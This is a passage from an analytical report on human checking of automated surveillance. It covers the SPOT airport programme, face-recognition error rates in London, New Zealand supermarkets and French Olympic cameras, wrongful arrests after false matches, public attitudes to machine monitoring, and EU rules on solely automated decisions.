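Most participants in these experiments were students or volunteers with nothing at stake, so the results may overstate automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks like those in their own work. Other studies of such experts did find the bias, but it was much weaker. However, the passport officers were also experts doing a familiar task, and they made many mistakes even without a verdict to mislead them.

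Working conditions can make checking harder in other ways. Fysh and Bindemann report that an operator may have to watch up to seven passport gates at once, while the students in their experiments looked at one pair of faces at a time. The experiments lasted less than an hour, and the students knew the researchers were measuring their performance.

Face-recognition software usually meets the first condition for a useful second check, since it finds matches that people would miss. A useful check also requires people and software to make different mistakes, which they only partly do. Edakoth's volunteers recognised most false matches, but Kokje's participants independently made about a quarter of the software's errors. The workplace determines whether the checker is paying attention and can correct a mistake before it does harm.

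## How many alerts are right, and what happens when they are wrong?

In a laboratory, researchers know which faces match, but at an airport or on a street, somebody has to check afterwards whether an alert was right. Organisations disagree about what "right" means. Some count arrests, while others count an alert as right if the camera detected a man on the railway line, even if he works there.

### Airport officers without software

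SPOT, the American programme in which airport officers looked for signs of stress, fear or deception, is a useful comparison because people did the filtering, though they did it rather like software. According to *Aviation Security* (2010), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), officers gave passengers points for particular behaviours and features of their appearance. Passengers whose total exceeded a threshold went to secondary screening, and those who exceeded another threshold there were referred to the police.

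The audit confirms the totals for May 2004 to August 2008, but the figure of 2 billion passengers counts everyone who boarded a plane at an airport with the programme, and officers can't have watched them all closely. The 14,104 people usually described as interviewed are actually those whom officers referred to the police. The police arrested 1,083 of them, or one in 13 of those referred and one in 140 of the 151,943 people sent to secondary screening.

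The largest group of arrests, 427, was for being in the country illegally. Another 209 people had outstanding warrants, 166 had fraudulent documents and 125 had suspected drugs. Officials of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which ran SPOT, identified no direct link to terrorism in any of these cases. They also told the auditors they didn't know whether SPOT had ever led to the arrest of a terrorist.

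GAO's main objection was that TSA had introduced SPOT across the country without first validating the science behind it. Nobody knew, for example, whether the officers did better than random selection. If one in 140 randomly chosen passengers would also have had a warrant, a false document or something similar, random selection would have led to as many arrests. The Department of Homeland Security, TSA's parent department, planned to make this comparison, but GAO warned that its plan would not fully establish whether officers could reliably identify dangerous passengers.

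GAO also looked for missed targets, which few evaluations of surveillance do. It found that at least 16 people allegedly involved in six terrorist plots had passed through eight SPOT airports, on at least 23 occasions. One was flying to Pakistan for training to attack the New York subway. These cases are limited evidence of failure, because someone on the way to a training camp may not be nervous at the airport, and nobody had established what the officers on duty saw. GAO suggested studying airport video to find out.

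The day after the audit came out, TSA (2010) defended the programme on its blog, assuring nervous travellers that officers allow for normal airport behaviour and look for people who stand out from it. TSA also told the auditors that SPOT was partly meant to deter terrorists, which is hard to measure. By November 2013, TSA had spent about $900 million on the programme, and GAO's *Aviation Security* (2013) advised the agency to limit future funding.

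### Face recognition in London

Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed six of the Metropolitan Police's early trials of live face recognition. In their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology* (2019), they counted 42 alerts they could assess. Officers dismissed 16 as not credible and tried to act on the other 26. They lost four people in the crowd and stopped 22, of whom 14 were the wrong person and eight the right one. The eight verifiably correct alerts were 19% of the 42.

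The trials also give a rough measure of how often officers caught false alerts. If all 16 dismissed alerts were wrong, officers rejected 16 of the 30 known false alerts, or about half. But nobody checked the identities of the people in those 16 alerts, so some may have been wanted.

The force's recent figures are far better. From September 2024 to September 2025, it scanned more than 3 million faces and counted ten false alerts, none of which led to an arrest, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 962 arrests from the deployments over the same period. If each arrest followed a separate correct alert, at most about 1% of alerts were false (10 out of 972). The police now count the false alerts themselves, but that alone is unlikely to explain a rise in the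 share of correct alerts from 19% to about 99%.

The force defends the technology by pointing to the people it catches. More than a quarter of the 962 arrests involved violence against women and girls, and the suspects included people wanted for rape and strangulation. By then, live face recognition had led to over 1,400 arrests, and more than 1,000 of those arrested had been charged or cautioned. In 2026, the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* reported a total of more than 2,100 arrests, and 12 false alerts in the previous year.

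The fixed cameras in Croydon led to 173 arrests in six months, or one every 35 minutes of use, according to UKPOL's *Met Police Says Facial Recognition Pilot Helped Arrest Wanted Offenders*. Some of those arrested were wanted for kidnap or rape, and 37 had breached conditions set by a court. The police also reported that local crime fell by 10.5% compared with the same period a year earlier. Determining whether the cameras caused this fall would require knowing how crime changed in similar areas without them.

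Eight of the ten false alerts in the 2024–25 figures were about black people. The force replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Whether it is significant depends on the share of black people among those who walked past the cameras. If half were black, eight or more of ten false alerts would involve black people by chance about 5% of the time. If a quarter were, this would happen about once in 2,400 times. The watchlist matters too, since a list with many black faces will have more black lookalikes in the crowd.

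### Per face or per alert

When Fussey and Murray published their results, the police said their system made an error in only about one case in 1,000. The police were measuring errors as a share of faces scanned, while the researchers were measuring them as a share of alerts. Both kinds of figure can be true of the same system, as the earlier example of a million passers-by showed.

Three recent deployments show that the rate per face is a poor guide to how many alerts are right. The first is London's, described above. Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) reports that a British Transport Police pilot at London railway stations scanned over 330,000 faces and produced one false alert and no correct ones. 1News' *Foodstuffs successfully trials facial recognition* (2025) reports that a 2024 trial in 25 New Zealand supermarkets,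 run by the retailer Foodstuffs North Island, scanned 225,972,004 faces and raised 1,742 alerts, of which 1,208 were confirmed matches.

| | Faces scanned | Alerts wrong or unconfirmed | Share of faces | Share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police | Over 3 million | 10 | 0.0003% | At most about 1% |
| New Zealand supermarkets | 226 million | 534 | 0.0002% | 31% |
| British Transport Police | Over 330,000 | 1 | 0.0003% | 100% |

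The three systems' rates of mistaken flags per face look almost the same. An officer deciding whether to stop somebody needs the last column, because the software has already flagged that person. The rate per face is more useful to someone who wants to know how likely a single scan is to flag them by mistake.

The supermarkets scanned more than 40 times as many faces as New Zealand has inhabitants, so they must have scanned the same shoppers repeatedly. A regular customer's risk of an error over the seven months was therefore higher than the error rate per scan.

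Small numbers of alerts are also easy to overinterpret. The single false alert at the railway stations doesn't show that the software is always wrong. Sussex Police called their system "100 percent" accurate after 61 correct alerts from 180,000 faces, according to Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*. But a system that got 2% of its alerts wrong would have a 29% chance of getting 61 in a row right.

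### When supermarket staff check the match

In the New Zealand trial, the human check seems to have stopped most of the false alerts. Staff still approached nine shoppers they had misidentified, and asked two of them to leave, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *New Zealand privacy inquiry into supermarket use of facial recognition technology*. If all 534 unconfirmed alerts were wrong, and these nine were the only other errors, staff caught 98% of the false alerts, which is better than the volunteers did in the laboratory experiments. But some of the 534 may have been real offenders whom staff didn't recognise.

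One woman took a case to New Zealand's Human Rights Review Tribunal after staff wrongly made her leave a supermarket in Rotorua. She argued that the technology was discriminatory.

The country's Privacy Commissioner concluded that the trial was lawful, although the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Inquiry into Foodstuffs North Island trial use of facial recognition technology* (2025) calls the level of privacy intrusion high. The commissioner wanted improvements before the supermarkets used the system permanently or in more stores. Foodstuffs says the trial helped reduce retail crime and that its only motive was to keep staff and customers safe.

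### French cameras, event by event

France's official evaluation of the Olympic video software distinguishes two kinds of wrong alert. The software may misread the picture, or it may correctly report something of no interest, such as a maintenance worker on the tracks. RATP, the Paris transport operator, recorded both kinds during the Olympics, and the Comité d'évaluation published the results.

| Event | Alerts | Technically correct | Useful to staff |
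|---|---|---|---|
| Person in a forbidden area | 1,546 | 1,222 (79%) | 11 |
| Overcrowding | 346 | 305 (88%) | 1 |
| Abandoned object | 193 | 42 (22%) | 2 |

Three quarters of the software's 2,085 alerts were correct by the technical measure, but 14 alerts, or about one in 150, were useful.

The national railway SNCF had similar technical results. Over 56 days, 74% of its alerts about people in forbidden areas were correct, compared with 33% of those about abandoned objects. During the Paralympics, the Paris police got 401 alerts about overcrowding, 42 of them false. All 21 of their alerts about people or vehicles going the wrong way were correct.

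Fires and falls were much harder to detect. The software mistook car lights, illuminated signs and sunlit fountains for fires. In Cannes it once mistook the pavement for a person lying on the ground. The Paris police dropped the fall detector before the Games because it confused people with any object of about the same size.

Very few alerts led anyone to go and look. SNCF staff did so three times during the Olympics, each time because somebody had entered a forbidden area. In Cannes, officers went out once across all the events, after the software detected a weapon at the Christmas market. It was a blunt katana that somebody had won at the funfair.

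The committee partly blames the Olympics for this, because so many police officers and staff were present that they usually saw problems themselves. One camera watched an entrance that police were already guarding. The software did better where people were scarce, such as on a large uninhabited island near the rowing venue. RATP also halved the time its staff took to respond to alerts. The committee called the system's practical value limited but real.

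The experiment's original authorisation ran until 31 March 2025. A report to the Assemblée nationale discussed using the software again at the 2030 Winter Olympics, and the new law mentioned earlier has extended the experiment to 2030.

### A cheque in Kentucky

A false match does the most harm when several people in turn treat it as established.

In 2024, police in Kentucky arrested and jailed Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud after face-recognition software matched him to the suspect. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that prosecutors dropped the charges the next year, after Osorio showed that he wasn't at the bank when somebody presented the cheque.

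Osorio is suing the detective for allegedly relying on the match alone. The detective had the best chance to stop the case, because the time at the bank was known and Osorio's whereabouts could be checked. According to the complaint, under existing department policy a match was only a lead and couldn't establish identity. A supervisor enforcing that policy could have asked for other evidence before the arrest, and prosecutors could have asked for it afterwards, but Osorio ended up having to supply it.

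In November 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss the suit, ruling that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The judge has not yet decided whether the detective did what Osorio alleges.

A judge who approves an arrest warrant could also stop such a case, but only if the police say where the name came from. Kimberlee Williams spent six months in jail after a false match in Maryland. ACLU's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* says the police concealed the match from the court when they applied for the warrant.

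The ACLU, a civil liberties group that campaigns against police use of the technology, counts Williams as the fourteenth person in the United States known to have been wrongfully arrested in this way. Another is Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother whom US Marshals arrested at gunpoint while she was babysitting in Tennessee. She is suing the city of Fargo and a detective for $10 million, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026).

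### A cancelled alert near Baltimore

On October 20, 2025, a student called Taki Allen was sitting outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. He had just eaten a bag of Doritos. The county's schools use Omnilert, software that searches camera images for guns. The timeline in Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) shows how quickly people corrected its mistake, and how little that helped:

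- 7:04 p.m.: Omnilert issued an alert.
- 7:05 to 7:06 p.m.: Two school safety managers and a police department official reviewed it and cancelled it.
- 7:17 p.m.: The school's principal reported the alert to the police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct.
- 7:23 p.m.: The first officer arrived, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

Allen told The Banner, a local news outlet, that several officers pointed their guns at him, told him to get on the ground, handcuffed him and searched him. They found the empty bag.

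Within two minutes, the reviewers had done what a second-level decision-maker should do. But the alert had also gone straight to other people. According to The Banner, the state's inspector general for education found that 15 people received it, ten of them in the police department. The principal opened it on a phone, watched the video and zoomed in on the student's hand, which made it easy to overlook the text message cancelling the alert. The principal noticed that message only after the police had cleared the grounds.

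The principal tried to contact safety staff, and could have prevented the response by reaching the safety office before calling anyone else. The school's officer could have asked whether the reviewers had confirmed the alert, and so could the precinct, since one of the three people who had cancelled it worked with the police. Instead, by the time officers set off, a possible gun in a picture had become "a suspicious person with a weapon", a description they had much less reason to doubt than the picture.

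Accounts of the software's mistake differ. A company spokesperson said the lighting and other problems with the image made the bag look like a gun. The inspector general concluded that the software had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand, and found no bias because the software analyzes only objects, not race or gender. Allen's grandfather believes race played a part, and this finding doesn't fully address his concern. Software that takes no account of race can still make more mistakes about some groups, and he also asked whether the principal would have called the police about white students.

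School officials said at the time that Omnilert had worked as intended. A county councilman who reviewed the incident with them said they had shared examples of the system helping to prevent bad outcomes. Since 2023 the system has sent staff thousands of alerts, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police. Reviewers therefore normally stop nearly every alert, and anyone who bypasses them is very likely to be passing on a false alarm.

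The district retrained its administrators in November. The inspector general recommended reconsidering how many people receive alerts and sending them through Omnilert's app instead of by text message, so that everyone sees them in the same format. Allen is in therapy and avoids the benches where he was sitting.

### A burglary 100 miles away

*The rise of facial recognition policing* (Wilding, 2026) reports that police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, at his home in Southampton on 8 January 2026 for a burglary in Milton Keynes, more than 100 miles away. Software had matched the suspect to a photograph of Choudhury that the police already held.

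People could have stopped this arrest before the officers reached the door. In December 2025, the National Physical Laboratory had reported that the search software for the Police National Database was, in some circumstances, more likely to wrongly match black and Asian people than white people. Choudhury is British Asian. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners, which represents the elected officials who oversee police forces in England and Wales, responded that the police had introduced the technology without adequate safeguards. It said there was no evidence of harm in any individual case, but that this was "more by luck than design" (quoted by Choudhury's solicitor in *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested*, Gould, 2026). Those responsible for the database could have restricted the searches or warned every force about the risk of wrong matches. Before deciding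 to arrest Choudhury, the investigators could also have looked for evidence that placed him in Milton Keynes, or asked him where he had been.

Thames Valley Police released Choudhury without further action. It later told him that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology", according to Liberty Investigates' *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*. The force apologised for the distress but denied that the arrest was unlawful. Choudhury is claiming damages for false imprisonment and breaches of data protection, human rights and equality law, as Doughty Street Chambers' *Automated facial recognition software* reports.

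An officer told Choudhury that there was no need to raise the case for wider organisational learning, because the force was already reviewing its use of face recognition at a strategic level. But reviewers need cases like this one to find out how officers handle bad matches. The police have also taken a second photograph of Choudhury, who fears it could lead to more false matches. He sometimes needs security clearance for his work and now has another arrest to explain.

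### Errors nobody counts

Choudhury's arrest and the match in the Kentucky case both came from searches of stored photographs, so neither would be counted among the false alerts of a live system. London's rate of ten false alerts in 3 million faces therefore doesn't measure the accuracy of these searches. The only US figure is a count of known wrongful arrests, without the number of searches or the number of arrests that followed them. That count is probably too low, because a defendant who never learns about a match can't attribute the arrest to it.

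An innocent person can be arrested after an alert that counts as correct. Big Brother Watch's *Man hauled to court after facial recognition mistook him for someone else* (April 2026) described a roofer whom police wrongly arrested at a live face-recognition deployment in London. They held him for 24 hours and took him to court before he could clear his name. The Metropolitan Police responded with a statement about searches of stored photographs, quoted in GB News' *Police slammed for 'Orwellian overreach'*. It said that these searches produce only leads and that people review every potential match. The statement's focus on these searches suggests that a mistaken one had put the roofer on the watchlist. If so, the live camera correctly recognised him as the man on the list, but he should not have been on it.

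Even less is known about how many targets the software misses. The railway pilot produced no correct alerts, which could mean that nobody on the watchlist passed the cameras, or that several people did and the software missed them all. A police force that raised its threshold for alerts would publish a better error rate while missing more wanted people, and the published figures would not show the additional misses.

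The French committee repeatedly asked for checks on missed events, but operators rarely made them. SNCF compared its alerts with incidents reported to its command post and found none that the software should have caught. The Paris police did no such checks until the committee noticed that the software had detected two police patrols entering a forbidden area. At its request, the police checked whether there had been any others that day and found none. The committee had also wanted staff to leave bags or enter forbidden areas on purpose, which would have been an easy way to measure misses for several kinds of event.

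Alerts that people wrongly dismiss are easier to investigate, because the software has already found them. A second reviewer could check a sample without knowing what the first decided. In the London trials that Fussey and Murray observed, this would have meant comparing 16 pairs of pictures.

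## How machine surveillance feels to the people watched

Counts of wrong alerts cover only the people a system flags. Most people it watches never trigger an alert, but some of them still mind being watched. SAPIENT's prediction of discomfort also covered people who are never flagged.

### What SAPIENT meant by discomfort

In the chapter that contains the prediction, Bellanova and colleagues judged each surveillance technology by how intrusive it was for the person watched, how comfortable it was for the operator and how quickly it returned results. Operators usually fared better than the people they watched.

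| Technology | Person watched | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Airport body scanner | Can be intrusive; some critics called it a "virtual strip search" | Often comfortable |
| Audio sensors | Particularly uncomfortable; many areas refused cameras that could pick up conversations | Comfortable |
| Electronic monitoring at home | Less intrusive than prison, but disrupts daily life | Relatively comfortable |
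| Matching people with a profile | Uncomfortable for anyone the system matches wrongly | Comfortable |

Operators were usually comfortable because of distance. Someone who monitors an electronic tag from an office never has to meet the person wearing it. DNA sampling was an exception, because a police officer may have to take blood or saliva from someone who doesn't consent. Cameras in public places were fairly comfortable for both the operators and the people watched. Bellanova and colleagues also considered face recognition fairly unintrusive, because people are used to cameras, but noted that wrong matches could be uncomfortable.

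These ratings are the researchers' own judgements, based on press reports, court cases and academic work. They did not measure how anyone felt. "Comfortable" seems to mean mainly that the operator avoids an awkward encounter, since the ratings leave out the boredom of waiting for a rare alert.

Body scanners don't fit the prediction neatly, because automation made them less intrusive by replacing images of passengers' bodies with a generic outline. Some people also prefer a scan to a pat-down. But officers still pat down passengers whom the scanner flags, so the benefit goes mostly to those it doesn't flag.

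### Unease, harm and rights

Discomfort is a poor measure of what surveillance does to people, because their discomfort depends on what they know about the surveillance. Bellanova and colleagues point out that people may not notice a hidden explosives sensor. If discomfort were the measure, secret surveillance would appear harmless until somebody found out about it.

Unease is different from measurable harm and from the infringement of rights. A traveller who dislikes giving fingerprints but crosses the border without delay has suffered unease. A traveller who misses a flight because a gate wrongly refused them has suffered a harm that could be measured in money, even if the airport broke no law.

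A person's rights can be at stake without either of these. According to the legal chapter of the SAPIENT report, the European Court of Human Rights holds that a public authority interferes with someone's privacy when it stores information about their private life, whether or not anyone uses it later. The interference is lawful if it has a proper legal basis, pursues a legitimate aim and is necessary in a democratic society. Otherwise it violates the person's rights, even if they never hear of it.

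All three can occur together. A British camera recorded a man's suicide attempt, and the footage reached the media. The court ruled in 2003 that its release had violated his right to privacy. Most of the damage came from that release, so better camera software would not have prevented it.

### When a machine feels worse than a person

Besides SAPIENT's ratings, the research on unease includes four experiments in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024), which tested whether people mind being watched by a machine more than being watched by a person.

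First, they asked 107 American adults to recall one occasion when artificial intelligence had monitored and evaluated them, and another when a person had. On a seven-point scale, the participants rated their sense of autonomy at 2.81 under the machine and 3.32 under the person. They rated their desire to resist at 3.54 under the machine and 2.93 under the person. However, the occasions may have differed in other ways, such as how much was at stake.

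The next two experiments removed most of this problem by giving everyone the same task. University students met on a video call to invent ideas for a theme park. Some believed that a research assistant was monitoring them, and others believed that an AI was. The researchers had actually created an account and named it "AI". After three minutes, every group got a message saying it wasn't coming up with enough ideas. Each student then worked alone for five minutes on attractions for the park.

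| | Watched by "AI" | Watched by a person |
|---|---|---|
| 157 students: criticised the surveillance | 30.9% | 6.6% |
| 157 students: ideas per person | 6.07 | 8.37 |
| 117 students: criticised the surveillance | 11.7% | 0% |
| 117 students: ideas per person | 6.18 | 7.74 |

The figures for the 117 students are the better evidence. With the larger group, the research assistant delivered the message aloud and left the call in between, while the AI delivered it in writing. With the 117 students, Schlund and Zitek had both watchers send written messages and stay for the whole task. The difference in criticism shrank but remained, and students still produced about a fifth fewer ideas when the AI watched them.

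Schlund and Zitek's explanation is that people overestimate how well others can read their intentions, but expect a machine to miss the context. Someone who stares at the ceiling while thinking trusts a human supervisor to understand this, but may feel they have to look busy when a machine is watching. The students reported less autonomy under the machine, which statistically accounted for their complaints but not for the drop in the number of ideas they produced. That drop could have another cause, such as trouble concentrating.

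### When a machine feels better

Raveendhran and Fast (2021), in *Humans judge, algorithms nudge*, found nearly the opposite in five experiments with 3,499 people. They suggest that people dislike being tracked largely because somebody may think badly of them, which they don't expect of an algorithm.

In one experiment, 117 business-oriented students had to choose between two versions of an app that would track them during a test, recording how long they spent on each question and how often they switched screens. An algorithm analysed the data in one version and a person did in the other. The promised improvement in performance was the same for both. About 79% chose the algorithm. After the test, 17% of those who thought only an algorithm had tracked them wrote about feeling judged, compared with 36% of those who thought a person was involved.

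In another experiment, 215 MBA students answered questions about two job offers that differed only in whether a person or an algorithm analysed data from a badge that recorded social interactions. They said they were more likely to accept the job where the algorithm did the analysis (3.54 out of 7, against 2.66), and they expected to have more autonomy there.

People who would rather be tracked by an algorithm than by a person may still dislike being tracked. In an experiment with 1,063 adults, 82% liked an imaginary workplace with no tracking. This fell to 47% when an algorithm did the tracking and to about 41% when a person did. Most of the drop came from the tracking itself.

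### What could reconcile the experiments

The purpose of the tracking explains some of the disagreement. Each team ran an experiment in which workers imagined that their employer would use the data either to give them feedback or to judge them. Raveendhran and Fast asked 1,101 people how acceptable the tracking was, while Schlund and Zitek asked 814 people how much autonomy they would feel. The table shows the average answers on seven-point scales.

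| | Acceptance: algorithm | Acceptance: person | Autonomy: algorithm | Autonomy: person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For feedback | 3.28 | 2.81 | 3.18 | 3.03 |
| To judge the worker | 2.91 | 2.59 | 2.49 | 2.85 |

When the data were used only for feedback, the results of both experiments tended to favour the algorithm, although the difference in autonomy could have been due to chance. The results still conflict when the employer would use the data to judge workers. Raveendhran and Fast's participants continued to prefer the algorithm, while Schlund and Zitek's felt less free under it.

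The details of the scenarios may explain the rest. Raveendhran and Fast's badge recorded how people dealt with colleagues, and many people would not want someone in human resources to study that. The algorithm analysed the data, but "your company" made the decisions, so participants could assume that a manager would make the final decision. Schlund and Zitek's algorithm evaluated sales calls. A call can go badly because the customer was rude, and a worker may doubt that software would take this into account.

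If this is right, people's fear that a person will think badly of them is separate from their fear that a machine will misunderstand them. The first probably matters more when surveillance reveals something embarrassing, such as the shape of a body, and the second when innocent behaviour, such as waiting beside somebody else's suitcase, can look guilty.

People's preferences also depend on what they get in return. *Worse Than Human?* (2022) surveyed consumers about decisions that affected their welfare, varying factors such as accuracy, speed and cost. Consumers often preferred to have an algorithm decide, especially when it offered benefits over a person.

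None of these experiments tested an arrangement with a second-level decision-maker. This could be the most comfortable option for people who never trigger an alert, since no person looks at them. People flagged by mistake could experience both fears at once, because a machine has misunderstood them and a person is judging them as a result. Raveendhran and Fast leave such combinations to future research.

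The participants were also students, online volunteers and office workers, many of whom only imagined the surveillance. A worker who dislikes a tracking badge can look for another job, but a pedestrian has no comparable way to avoid police cameras on the street. Schlund and Zitek note that face recognition aimed at wrongdoing would be hard to present as helpful feedback. Their results on surveillance used for evaluation therefore seem more relevant to policing than their results on surveillance used for feedback, but a theme-park exercise is very different from facing possible arrest.

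### What Europeans said about smart cameras

Brockdorff, Garzia and Mundle (2014), in *European citizens’ beliefs and attitudes towards smart surveillance and privacy*, analysed 42 group discussions about public surveillance with 353 people in 14 countries. Participants expected an automated process to be more objective than one involving people, but feared that it would misinterpret what it detected. Most wanted technology combined with human judgement.

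Participants who wanted a combination of human operators and software may have been asking for the second-level role that SAPIENT called a relegation, but they could also have meant an operator who watches freely and uses software to help. Some participants thought that smart systems could be better for privacy than traditional ones, partly because they might reduce the misuse of data.

Participants' views also varied with the place and the technology. They generally accepted surveillance at airports and tolerated cameras in public places. They disagreed about sound sensors and considered electronic tagging extreme. Most rejected the idea that extensive surveillance would make them safer, and many felt less safe because they worried about what the state or a thief might do with the data. The organisers recruited people partly through personal contacts, so the discussions are better evidence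 of how people reason than of how many hold each view.

The SurPRISE project had a larger sample. According to Dibb of Coventry University, 1,800 people attended 12 "citizen summits" in nine countries, and the organisers tried to match each country's social mix. Participants in each country discussed two of three technologies: smart cameras, smartphone tracking and deep packet inspection, which examines the contents of internet traffic. They spent a day receiving information, discussing it in small groups and voting electronically. This gave them more time to think than people who answer a telephone poll, but their views may no longer have been typical of the wider public.

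The SurPRISE project's *Final publishable summary report* found that trust in the institutions running a surveillance system was a key reason for accepting it, while how threatened people felt had only a limited effect on acceptance. People were much more willing to accept surveillance of specific targets than of everyone. *A roadmap for developing acceptable surveillance based security measures*, which analyses the project's data, adds that people tended to oppose measures that could embarrass them or expose sensitive information.

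Live face recognition is hard to place on this scale because it scans everyone to find a few people. Police can call it targeted and campaigners can call it blanket surveillance, both honestly, so poll answers may depend heavily on which description comes first.

These discussions took place more than a decade ago, before British police began using live face recognition routinely. More recent research has focused on surveillance at work. *Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance* (van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden, 2025) argues that "decontextualization", the loss of the circumstances behind a piece of data, is a neglected reason why workers comply with algorithmic surveillance, alter it or resist it. The paper uses three rounds of survey answers from 435 Europeans who do paid tasks online. Like Schlund and Zitek's experiments, it suggests that people care whether the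 watcher can understand what they were doing.

### Changing lawful behaviour

People who fear that a machine will misclassify their behavior can protect themselves by acting in ways it treats as normal. Schlund and Zitek quote a student who took exams under software that looks for signs of cheating: "I try to become like a mannequin during tests now." The student had stopped making permitted movements because the software might flag them.

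Similar software in a station could have the same effect on people who run for trains or wait for a long time without boarding one. Those who already move and behave like most of the crowd would have little to change. Someone with a tic, a limp or nowhere else to sit might have to work hard to look normal, or stay away.

Brockdorff and colleagues played people a fictional phone call in which an official at a job centre knew far too much about the caller's health, money and private life, then asked them what they would do. Some said they would censor themselves online, pay in cash or use their phones less. Others said they would complain to the data protection authority. They stated these intentions minutes after hearing a deliberately alarming recording, and people often don't carry out such plans.

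There is also evidence from people's behavior. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after June 2013, when newspapers revealed the extent of American internet surveillance. This looks like a chilling effect, in which fear of being watched discourages people from doing something lawful. But page views don't show who stopped reading or why, and internet surveillance may affect people differently from a camera they can see.

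Workplace studies that Raveendhran and Fast cite found that some employees avoided monitored areas or hid their most innovative techniques from managers. An employer who looked only at the monitoring data would never learn about those techniques. Similarly, police using cameras at a protest can count the people who came, and perhaps those they arrested, but not the people who stayed home because of the cameras.

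Some people change their behaviour after a bad experience. Taki Allen, who did nothing wrong, avoids the benches where police handcuffed him. This is a lasting harm that error rates don't measure.

### When a gate sends a traveller to an officer

At a border, most people can see the machine's decision because the gate either opens or stays shut. If it stays shut, the traveller has to walk to an officer while others watch. Even if the officer lets them through within a minute, they have lost time, may feel embarrassed, and have had to answer questions that other passengers weren't asked.

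Bellanova and colleagues report that many travellers willingly had their irises scanned to avoid immigration queues, though others disliked the idea. Travellers were less comfortable with fingerprinting. Visitors fingerprinted on arrival in the United States said it made them feel like a "criminal", because they associated fingerprints with the police.

The EU's Entry/Exit System gives visitors less choice. They have to register their faces, and those who don't need a visa also give four fingerprints, unless they are under 12. The first registration takes extra time. If it adds one minute for each of 300 passengers and five officers share the work, the last passenger waits an hour longer. Portugal suspended the system at Lisbon airport at the end of December 2025 after queues of several hours. Such delays affect everyone in the queue, including people the machine would have accepted at once.

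Under the system, travellers may also have to prove their innocence. The system replaces passport stamps with electronic records and calculates whether each visitor has stayed too long. Suppose a visitor flies home in May, but a fault prevents the system from recording the departure. When the visitor returns in September, the record shows no departure. EU border rules allow officials to presume in such cases that a person has overstayed, unless the person provides credible evidence, such as a ticket. A visitor who has thrown away the boarding pass no longer has an exit stamp to use as proof.

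An officer can correct this kind of error, and the word "presume" allows the officer to use judgement. But the traveller has to find the evidence, possibly in a foreign language and with a connecting flight to catch. The officer sees a clear record on the screen and a nervous person at the desk, and may find the record more convincing.

Referrals affect some travellers more than others. NIST reported in 2019 that face-recognition software generally failed more often to match border photographs of people born in Africa and the Caribbean, especially older people. Fingerprint readers have trouble with worn fingertips, which are common among manual workers and old people. A gate may also repeatedly reject someone whose face has changed since their passport photo was taken.

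An average refusal rate doesn't show whether the same people are refused repeatedly. Suppose gates refuse 2% of genuine travellers, and everyone crosses 20 times. If the errors fall at random, about a third of travellers will be refused at least once (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%), and few will be refused more than twice. If the gates always refuse the same 2% of people, the other 98% never have a problem. The airport would report the same error rate in both cases. But in the second case, the automatic gate is just an extra queue before the officer for the 2% who are always refused, and after several trips they may reasonably start to feel that the border treats them as suspects.

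Not knowing the reason makes this worse. Unlike the supervising officer, the traveller may see only a red light or an instruction to seek assistance. A poor photograph, a dirty chip and a match in a police database can all look the same to the traveller. Border staff have a good reason to keep quiet about a police match, since an explanation could warn a wanted person. They have much less reason to keep quiet about a poor photograph. Telling the traveller would take a few seconds, and someone who knew the cause could get a new passport before the next trip.

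## Can the law guarantee a real human decision?

The EU adopted its first rule against decisions made by machines alone in 1995. That rule and most of its successors depend on the word "solely", so most of their protection no longer applies once a person takes a real part in the decision. Whether someone is protected therefore depends largely on what counts as taking part.

### From credit scores to police files

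Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive gave people a right not to be subject to some decisions "based solely on automated processing of data intended to evaluate certain personal aspects", such as performance at work, creditworthiness, reliability and conduct. The decision also had to have legal effects or significantly affect the person. A bank computer's refusal of a loan would meet these conditions, but a passport gate's comparison of two photographs arguably wouldn't, because it doesn't evaluate anybody's conduct or reliability. The directive didn't cover public security or criminal law, so it didn't apply to police surveillance.

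In 2008, the European Union extended the idea to police and courts in Framework Decision 2008/977/JHA. Article 7 kept the word "solely" but allowed automated decisions if a law authorised them and laid down "measures to safeguard the data subject's legitimate interests". This turned a personal right into a condition that governments could meet by passing such a law.

The framework decision covered only data that EU states exchanged with each other or with EU bodies. Article 7 could therefore have applied if Spanish police had compared passers-by with photographs from France, but not if the photographs had come from their own files. Peter Hustinx, then the European Data Protection Supervisor, regretted that the decision left out domestic data, according to EDRi's *Data protection framework decision adopted*.

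SMART, an EU research project led from Malta with Interpol among its partners, started from Article 7, which required a law with safeguards for automated decisions. In their proposal, the researchers asked "Where are these laws" and what they should contain (CORDIS). After three years, they concluded that European law was not ready for the growing use of automated decisions, and they drafted a model law to fill the gap.

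According to CORDIS, the model law would have allowed a smart surveillance system only after a privacy assessment, a security check and specific legal authorisation. An expert authority would also have had to assess the system's error threshold. Anyone affected by an outcome could have had a person reassess it and then appealed against the reassessment. They could also have seen the system's reasoning, unless this endangered a live operation. Extra safeguards would have applied if an outcome could lead to an arrest or if the system used a watchlist.

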